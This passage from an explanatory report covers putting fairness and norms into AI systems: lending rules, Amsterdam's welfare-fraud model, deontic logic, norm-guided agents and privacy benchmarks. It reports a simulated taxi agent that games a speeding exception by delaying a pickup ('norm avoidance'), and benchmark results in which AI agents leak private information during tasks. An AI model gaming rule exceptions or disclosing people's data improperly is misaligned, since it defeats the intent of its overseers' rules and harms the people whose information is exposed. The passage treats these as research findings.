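NCLC is also involved in the dispute. It and the Legal Defense Fund represent the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations, which sued the CFPB on October 29, 2026. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced the case, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as the second suit against the rule. If a court sets the rule aside, the effects test could return, and a bank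 that has stopped measuring its approval rates may lack the records to defend itself.

Under the CFPB's rule, it is still unlawful to treat applicants differently because of race (disparate treatment), which affects how a bank may pursue equal rates. Separate cut-offs by race are hard to reconcile with this ban because they use race openly in every decision. A method that uses group data only during training avoids using race when making decisions, though its legal position is less clear. The rule also amends the provisions on special purpose credit programmes, which lenders have used to reach disadvantaged borrowers.

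In European Union law, direct discrimination is less favourable treatment because of a protected attribute. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage and is not an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that software can't apply the test for indirect discrimination by itself, because judges decide in each case whom to compare, how large a disadvantage has to be and whether the reasons justify it. They still recommend a standard statistic, which compares outcomes among people who are alike in relevant respects, as evidence for judges to interpret.

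The computer scientist Hilde Weerts goes further in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, arguing that one can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred, and that preventing it means addressing its causes instead of adding "some optimization on top". This is a fair warning against treating a passed test as legal clearance, but testing beforehand can still catch a gap that would be hard to defend later.

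To test for such gaps, a bank needs sensitive data that European privacy law generally protects. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, process data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must apply safeguards, including deleting the data once the bias is corrected. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed widening this permission, so a bank should check the version in force. Even with the data, the bank still has to decide which gap counts as bias.

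### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

Few organisations have made all these choices as openly as Amsterdam. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. The Dutch public had just learned that the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, of childcare benefit fraud. Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people, find more real errors and avoid bias. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit homes unannounced, and the city found no wrongdoing in more than half of its investigations.

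The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city later gave its code and aggregate test results to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. These figures compare Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
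| Applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantages non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures, but a larger share of its flags were wrong for Dutch applicants. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the others were recorded as worth investigating, so by Chouldechova's formula the two groups cannot be equal on all the measures at once.

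The city chose to equalise the *false positive share*, the number of wrongly flagged people as a share of all applicants in each group, so that groups would carry an equal burden of unjustified investigations. Honest people in one group can still be more likely to be flagged than those in another. If the false positive share had been 13.7% in both groups, the model would have flagged 34% of non-Dutch applicants who had nothing to investigate, compared with 26% of Dutch ones, because a smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants were in that position.

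The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, the model wrongly selected non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It was also biased against men. Unusually, the city also checked its caseworkers, and found that they instead wrongly flagged more women and Dutch nationals.

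To correct the model, the city reweighted the training records. Among applications worth investigating, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. Among the other applications, it did the reverse. On the earlier applications, this almost eliminated the gap in false positive share between the two nationality groups. But the difference in how often flags were wrong grew substantially. The model had also already wrongly flagged parents more often than other people, and that gap widened.

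Several official bodies and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, did not. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the council's comments led the city to drop age and other variables. The council still wrote in March 2022 that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It considered the system disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that reweighting by nationality might not protect migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes. He also questioned whether it was legitimate to use past data to judge what people will do.

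The city went ahead with a pilot on live applications. Its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register lists the planned dates as April to July 2023, but Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than before and was hardly better at finding applications worth investigating. The bias had also reversed. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

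Part of the failure probably came from setting the cut-off too low, since more than half of the training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but it might not have removed the new bias. The cause of that bias is unknown, and some of the difference between groups may be due to chance, because dividing 1,600 people into groups leaves a smaller sample in each.

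In November 2023 the city official responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. The city estimated its cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Supporters had wanted another year of testing. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the project, pointed out that stopping meant returning to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always maintained this. She and other advocates wanted the city to address the rising cost of living and its own distrust of applicants.

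The test worked, revealing a violation before the city adopted the model permanently, but it could only detect violations of the norm the city had chosen. The council mainly objected to predicting suspicion at all, and no choice of weights could have resolved that objection.

### Choosing who decides

Pilots like Amsterdam's have led researchers to call for involving affected people earlier. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, which describes a study of benefit recipients' attitudes, warns that governments otherwise risk losing people's trust. Amsterdam did consult such people, so it also matters when people are consulted and what they can decide. The city presented its plan to the council two years after design began, and the council could influence the model's inputs but not stop the project. A bank that wants a panel to choose between the rows of the loan table should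 show it those numbers before training and say in advance which decisions the panel controls.

Panels are slow and can't rule on every case. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a model that predicts how individual people would judge, based on examples labelled by people from different groups. The user decides how many seats on a jury go to people with particular characteristics. For each new case, the system repeatedly draws juries of matching labellers, predicts each labeller's verdict and averages the verdicts within each jury. The final answer is the median of those averages.

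Suppose the bank uses this system to judge whether officers' notes are demeaning. The system predicts that residents of district 5 would rate a certain note 0.8 and that other people would rate it 0.3. If residents hold three of the twelve seats, the average is 0.43, which is below the 0.5 cut-off, so the bank does not flag the note. If they hold six, the average is 0.55 and the bank flags it.

An ordinary classifier makes the same kind of choice implicitly, by giving the most influence to whichever group supplied the most labels. Jury learning lets people inspect and dispute the allocation of influence, but someone still has to set it, and the method needs enough labels from each group to predict its members' views. The simulation also doesn't let jurors deliberate or reject the question. A jury model trained to judge welfare applications could not have expressed the Participation Council's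 view that the city should not score them.

Public input can also shape the written principles used to train a language model. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues had about 1,000 US adults propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the resulting principles. The model showed less social bias than one trained on principles Anthropic wrote, and performed about equally well on language and mathematics. Voting works best for finding principles that different groups share. A procedure that keeps only widely supported statements would leave out norms that some people support and others reject, and the bank's hardest choices are about those norms.

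### Contradictions in companies' written principles

Principles can contradict each other even when everyone involved supports all of them. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested the specifications in which AI companies describe how their models should behave. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model had to favour one value over another, and gave them to twelve leading models. They found principles that contradicted each other, wording that models interpreted differently, and guidance too vague to distinguish better answers from worse ones.

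Where the models disagreed strongly, their answers violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often. Looking for disagreement is therefore an easy way to find passages in the specification that need work. Disagreement can also reflect differences in training. In the study, model families consistently favoured different values, even though their training objectives were similar.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) describes how the people and programs that rank a model's answers during training must use considerable discretion when principles conflict or leave a case open. The model then learns their choices.

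The bank could use the same test before it gives a language model written instructions. Suppose it tells the model to give applicants the real reason for a refusal and never to reveal how the bank detects fraud. An applicant refused because of a fraud check then asks why. If one model explains the check and another invents a vague reason, the bank needs to state which instruction takes priority or write an answer that satisfies both, such as saying that it could not verify part of the file. Agreement between models is weaker evidence that the instructions are clear, because several models may misread a sentence in the same way, so staff should also read some of the answers on which the models agree.

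## Norms with exceptions and norms that depend on context

A norm can be hard to write down even when nobody disputes it. The bank's review norm has so far had the form "if the bank refuses an applicant, then a person has reviewed the file". That form suits a law of physics, which has no exceptions and nobody can break. But staff can break the review norm, breaking it creates new duties, and it has exceptions that nobody has listed.

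### Why "if X, then Y" is a poor form

If the bank refuses one applicant without review, the sentence "a person reviews every refusal" becomes false, but the norm requiring review still holds. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) points out that violating an obligation does not cancel it. *Deontic logic*, the logic of obligation, permission and related notions, represents the two claims separately. It adds an operator $O$, read as "it ought to be the case that". If $v$ means "a person reviews this refusal", then $Ov$ and $\neg v$ can both be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) lists other notions in the field, such as what is optional and what goes beyond the call of duty.

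Some duties arise only after a breach. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* uses the example of someone who breaks a promise to a friend and therefore ought to apologise. The bank has a similar case, where $c$ means "the bank reopens the file":

- $Ov$: the bank ought to review the refusal.
- $O(v \rightarrow \neg c)$: it ought to be that if the bank reviews the refusal, it does not reopen the file.
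- $\neg v \rightarrow Oc$: if the bank does not review the refusal, it ought to reopen the file.
- $\neg v$: the bank does not review the refusal.

All four statements can be true together in ordinary life. In standard deontic logic, the top two lines imply $O\neg c$ and the bottom two imply $Oc$. The bank then ought both to reopen the file and not to reopen it, which contradicts an axiom of the logic. Dropping that axiom makes things worse, because a single such conflict then implies that everything is both obligatory and forbidden.

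Carmo and Jones proposed separating ideal from actual obligations. The bank's ideal obligation is to review the refusal and leave the file closed. Once it has skipped the review, its actual obligation is to reopen the file. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and that the obligations are in force at different times. A bank can easily apply this reading, because the duty to review is in force until the refusal letter goes out, and the duty to reopen the file starts then.

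Exceptions cause a different problem. The bank may not need to review a refusal if the applicant has withdrawn the application, or if sanctions law forbids the loan regardless of the reviewer's opinion. Staff will also meet exceptions that nobody wrote down. In classical logic, adding a fact never removes a conclusion, so a rule gives wrong answers if its list of exceptions is incomplete. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) gives the example that you ought not to kill Fido the dog, but you ought to if Fido is attacking a child. *Non-monotonic* logics allow a new fact to cancel an earlier conclusion. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) argues that common sense needs this ability, since people jump to conclusions from incomplete information and revise them later.

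### A postcode rule with an exception to its exception

A *defeasible* rule holds unless a stronger rule overrides it. Defeasible deontic logic combines such rules with obligations and permissions. It represents a set of norms as facts, rules and a priority relation $>$ between conflicting rules.

Suppose the bank adopts three norms about postcodes. A postcode must not lower anyone's credit score. The bank may use it to take account of flood risk, for example when a house is the security for a loan. That permission lapses where flood zones closely track ethnicity. With $\Rightarrow_O$ for an obligation and $\Rightarrow_P$ for a permission, the rules are

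$$
\begin{aligned}
r_1 &: \text{scoring} \Rightarrow_O \neg\text{lower} \\
r_2 &: \text{scoring},\ \text{flood} \Rightarrow_P \text{lower} \\
r_3 &: \text{scoring},\ \text{flood},\ \text{tracks} \Rightarrow_O \neg\text{lower}
\end{aligned}
$$

with $r_2 > r_1$ and $r_3 > r_2$. "Lower" means that the postcode lowers the score, "flood" that the bank is assessing flood risk, and "tracks" that the local flood zones closely follow ethnicity.

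| Case | Rules that apply | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Personal loan | $r_1$ | The postcode must not lower the score |
| Mortgage, flood zones unrelated to ethnicity | $r_1$, $r_2$ | It may, because $r_2$ overrides $r_1$ |
| Mortgage, flood zones track ethnicity | $r_1$, $r_2$, $r_3$ | It must not, because $r_3$ overrides $r_2$ |
| Mortgage, nobody has checked | $r_1$, $r_2$ | It may |

The last row is probably not what the bank's customers would want. A rule applies only if its conditions are established, so the permission remains in force until somebody tests the flood zones, and a lender has a reason not to test them. Making a completed test a condition of $r_2$ reverses the burden. The word "closely" also needs a numerical threshold. In the earlier example, 90 of 100 applicants from one postcode belonged to group B, and Sharma's proxy test flagged that postcode at one strength of evidence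 but not at a stricter one. The same choice of threshold would decide whether the permission lapses there.

The logic can also express what must happen after a breach. In $\neg\text{lower} \otimes \text{rescore}$, the symbol $\otimes$ means that if the bank breaks the duty on the left, it must fulfil the one on the right, which is to recalculate the score without the postcode.

A fixed penalty in the loss cannot reproduce these conclusions. Suppose using the postcode would reduce the model's average loss by 0.05 on personal loans, by 0.03 on mortgages in ordinary flood zones and by 0.08 on mortgages where the zones track ethnicity. The last gain is the largest because the postcode there predicts both floods and the officers' low marks for group B. If the penalty for each affected applicant is $\lambda$, the trained model will use the postcode wherever the gain exceeds $\lambda$. Allowing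 it in ordinary flood zones requires $\lambda < 0.03$, but the model will then use it in the other two cases as well. If $\lambda$ is between 0.05 and 0.08, the model will not use the postcode in ordinary flood zones, where it is permitted, but will still use it where the zones track ethnicity, which is the worst of the three cases.

The bank could instead apply the rules to each case and penalise only the uses that they forbid. This would work for three rules, but someone would have to retrain the model whenever the rules or the flood maps changed, and still nobody would know from the penalty that they had to recalculate a score.

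### Attaching the rules to a learned model

Most systems that combine such rules with a learned model control an agent, such as a robot, rather than classify data. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) applies the rules case by case during training. A program translates the agent's situation and the current norms into defeasible deontic logic, a theorem prover draws the conclusions, and the agent receives a punishment only if its action breaks a duty in force. The method treats avoiding violations as a separate goal from earning rewards, and Neufeld found it effective regardless of the size of the punishment.

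Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, built on this work with a simulated taxi whose speeding rule is structured like the postcode rules. The taxi must not speed unless it is late with a passenger, and this exception does not apply in cities. The taxi learns to predict each action's future violations and future reward. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward from those with the fewest expected violations, so nobody has to decide how much reward a violation is worth.

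The taxi learned to avoid violations and earned a reward of 77, out of a possible 79 without violations. It also coped when the program reinstated the speed limit at random. In another version, waiting carried no penalty until the taxi had a passenger, so the taxi delayed collecting its passenger until the evening, when it would count as late and could speed. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*. A lending system could similarly steer applicants from certain postcodes towards loans secured on a house, where it is allowed to use the postcode because of flood risk.

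*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a fixed penalty against rules of this kind. In its simulation, a robot arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. The centre cell is forbidden, but the robot can earn permission to cross it by first taking the cube to a checkpoint. If the cube enters the centre illegally, the robot has a duty to move it out. A neural network predicts the result of each push, and the rules apply to the prediction before the robot acts. The table compares three ways of treating a push that the rules forbid, with 400 runs each.

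| Treatment of a forbidden push | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that never broke the rule on the centre cell |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the rules | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Add a fixed cost | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Discard the push | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The robot that received a fixed penalty for breaking the rule still broke it in more than half of its runs, because the shortcut often outweighed the penalty. The study used only one penalty, equal to half a cell of progress, and a higher one would probably have reduced the violations. Discarding forbidden pushes led to fewer violations but left many tasks unfinished, since a violation could leave the robot under orders to stop.

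Most of the remaining violations came from wrong predictions of where the cube would end up. With perfect information, the robot obeyed the full set of rules in 93% of runs, compared with 64.7% when it relied on its own predictions. Adding a safety margin around the cube raised the 64.7% to 88.7%. The errors also led the robot to infer duties it did not have. In 68 of the 129 cases where it concluded that it had to leave the centre cell, the cube was somewhere else. The bank would face this problem with $r_3$, because lenders usually have to estimate ethnicity. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) therefore separates the best decision given an agent's beliefs from the best decision given the facts.

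Waldner and colleagues also added a rule in the middle of a run. In 152 runs, the cube was in the centre cell when they added the rule, and in 112 of these it had been allowed there by a permission that the new rule removed. The robot moved the cube back to a legal cell by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs. Similarly, a bank whose flood permission lapses would have to decide what to do about the scores it has already lowered.

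These were small simulated worlds with about ten rules written by experts. Real statutes are longer, and studies such as *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) test whether language models can translate them into formal logic. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks that require reasoning about obligations and permissions under US legal and policy rules. A model can answer directly or write a program that applies the rules. On the hard cases, the best models reached only 44.4% on one set of numerical questions and an F1 score of 46.6% on questions about housing.

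### Who tells what to whom

Some norms depend so heavily on context that no action is right or wrong without it. Privacy is the best-studied example. In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed that privacy means *contextual integrity*, which requires information to flow in ways that fit the norms of the setting. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) lists the five things that describe a flow: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it passes.

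Suppose an applicant tells a loan officer that an illness caused her missed payments. She is both the sender and the subject, the officer is the recipient, the type is health information, and the terms are that the bank will use it only to assess her loan. This flow is proper. The officer would break the norm by telling her employer, which changes the recipient, and the bank would break it by using the information to sell her insurance, which changes the terms. The fact about her health is the same in each case, so a filter that marks health information as secret would block the proper flow along with the improper ones.

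Earlier tests found that language models often get this wrong. According to *IDP-Bench* (2026), the 2024 PrivacyLens study found that leading models leaked private information in over 25% of interactions and often behaved differently when carrying out a task than when answering questions about privacy. The 2025 CIMemories study found that models that keep a memory of their users frequently disclosed information improperly.

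*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents, each a language model with software that lets it use email, documents, calendars and other applications. In one of the 936 tasks, someone in a personnel department asks for an update on a job candidate. The agent finds a background check among the files and includes it in a message to the hiring manager, who does not need it. For each task, a language model judged which disclosures were improper from the viewpoints of people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy. The researchers kept an item only if all three viewpoints agreed, and they also checked it against the text of a privacy law or policy.

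| Agent | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak, one run | At least one leak in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| Kimi K3 in OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates don't represent everyday use, because Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to encourage agents to reveal too much, for instance by asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked something. The differences between agents are more informative. How well an agent did the task did not predict how much it leaked, and the same model leaked more in one software framework than in another.

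The leak rate also varied with the type of information. Averaged over the agents, it was 17.1% for credit card details and 29.4% for social security numbers, but 84.7% for personal preferences and 76.5% for travel bookings. The models seem to have learned which types of information are sensitive better than they have learned who should receive what. Unlike the policy-reading classifiers described earlier, the agents had no written policy to consult, so the test measured how well they inferred the norm themselves.

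Thornton and colleagues tested whether a model can write the policy. They invented a clinic with 105 documents and 24 people, and labeled each document with its sensitivity level and the roles that may read it. A simple program then used the labels to decide whether each person could read each document, for a total of 2,520 combinations. When language models wrote the labels instead, they matched the researchers' sensitivity level for 78% to 86% of documents, but the list of permitted roles for only 23% to 80%. Depending on the model, the program then wrongly allowed access in 9 to 64 of the 2,520 combinations and wrongly refused it in 26 to 100.

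One person wrote the reference labels, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. But the models were also inconsistent. When each labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed. Thornton and colleagues explain that a document's contents show how sensitive it is, but someone with authority has to decide who may read it.

They also gave the models 214 cases based on US court decisions about medical privacy. The most accurate model was right in 87.8% of them, but it allowed 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited. Because prohibited disclosures made up less than a tenth of the cases, a model could make many of the errors that matter most and still have high overall accuracy.

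### Norms that vary with role and culture

Everyday norms depend on context as much as privacy does, and there are too many for anyone to write as rules with priorities. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* observes that common sense has proved easier to learn from data than to formalise. The collections of everyday judgements described earlier mostly assume typical circumstances, whereas *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) contains 155,000 norms with their circumstances stated explicitly.

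Each entry gives a setting, a behaviour and conditions on the people or surroundings, and labels the behaviour as expected, okay or unexpected. Drinking coffee in a café is expected of a customer but not of a barista at work. Two conditions can each allow a behaviour separately but not together. It is usually fine for a waiter to drink soda and fine to drink soda while working, but not for a waiter to drink soda while working. To find such contrasts, the researchers gave people a behaviour and a setting and asked for circumstances that would make each label correct.

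A small language model trained on these entries predicted the label for new combinations of setting and behaviour with an F1 score of 72.1%. Part of the difficulty is that other people judged only about half of the entries fully correct. Ziems and colleagues trace the disagreements to differences in people's experience. For example, an annotator who knew a Cambodian New Year tradition marked honouring one's ancestors as normal on that day, while another who did not know the tradition marked it as unexpected.

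NormBank is a weak test of whether a model can adapt to different cultures. An entry can name a country, but all the annotators lived in the United States. A model with a high score has learned what these annotators believe about Cambodia, for example, which may differ from what Cambodians think. A proper test would need labels from people who live with the norms. It would also need separate scores for each country, since a good average can hide poor results for countries that rarely appear in the training data.

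The labels are also descriptive. Ziems and colleagues chose the word "expected" to avoid saying what people ought to do, and they warn against using the collection for advice. A model that treated the labels as prescriptive would have the same weakness as Delphi.

### Words with unsettled cases

Rules with priorities still depend on the words in them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of general words *open texture*. He thought better drafting could not remove it, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in cases they did not foresee.

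The bank's rule uses the word "postcode". A model could use the distance to the nearest branch or the average house price in a street in the same way, though neither is a postcode. Disagreement over whether the rule covers them differs from the disputes in the previous section, which remain even when everyone agrees on the context and on what the words mean.

Even a rule about a cube and a grid leaves choices that an engineer has to make and a legislator would be unlikely to think of. Waldner and colleagues had to decide whether the cube is "in" a cell when its centre is there or when any part of it is, and whether passing through a cell on the way counts. They scored the same runs under several readings. The robot that discarded forbidden pushes obeyed the rule in 65.5% of runs on the strictest reading and 97.8% on the most lenient.

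Rules for language models are often much vaguer. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's earlier list of principles for Claude. They had five openly available models judge whether replies in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. That share was above 85% for two rules, one on equality and one on desiring only humanity's benefit.

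This measure makes disagreement look large because it counts a conversation even if only one of the five models differs from the rest. If each model independently departed from the usual answer 13% of the time, at least one would do so in about half of the conversations. But a developer normally relies on a single model for these judgements and would not notice that another would have decided differently.

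He and colleagues tested two remedies from law. One is to tell the model how to read the rule. They wrote 12 instructions based on the principles judges use to interpret statutes. A narrow reading keeps to the words, so the bank's rule would cover only the postcode, while a broad reading follows the rule's purpose and would also cover the distance to a branch. Without an instruction, the models mostly leaned towards broad readings, but not for every rule. On the five rules the models disagreed about most, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when they had no instruction. The instructions that helped varied from rule to rule.

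The other remedy is to reword the rule. A language model proposed new versions, and the researchers kept the ones that 12 different ways of reading the rule agreed on most. They scored disagreement from 0 (complete agreement) to 1 (an even split).

| Original rule: "Your response must…" | Disagreement | Revised rule | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
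| respect everyone's privacy, reputation, property and so on | 0.345 | not infringe upon them | 0.096 |
| minimise long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.016 |

The first revision is easier to satisfy than the original, although most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. Readers could disagree about whether a soup recipe complied with the original rule, since it does not oppose torture, but it clearly complies with the revision because it does not promote torture either. Some of the agreement probably comes from this weaker requirement, and He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgements may still differ from what the rule's author intended. Similarly, the bank could make everyone agree about its postcode rule by limiting it to the postcode itself, but a model could then use street-level house prices.

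Courts also follow precedent, meaning earlier rulings on similar facts. He and colleagues discuss this practice but did not test it. For the bank, a precedent might record that a model used the distance to the nearest branch, that the bank treated this as using the postcode because branches were rare in group B's districts, and that the rule therefore applied. The reason matters more than the verdict because it indicates that the precedent does not extend to distance to a flood barrier, which the verdict alone would not show. Precedents settle unclear cases one at a time, so the bank does not have to foresee them when it writes the rule.

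To decide new cases, the bank could run several models, or one model with several reading instructions, and refer a case to a person whenever the answers differ. With rules as vague as the 20 above, more than half of all cases would go to staff, so the bank should reword the rules first. Thornton and colleagues suggest, but have not yet tested, a related arrangement in which a language model describes each document, an accountable person approves the list of who may read it, and a program enforces the list. For the postcode rule, a model could report which features of an application reveal where someone lives, and a named person could decide which of them count as a postcode.

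If that person writes down each decision and the reason for it, referral also supplies the precedents. The bank would then be relying on records of past decisions again, as it did with its loan officers' marks, but those marks came without reasons. When the reason is written down, an applicant or a regulator who thinks a precedent is wrong can dispute the reason and ask the bank to overrule the precedent.
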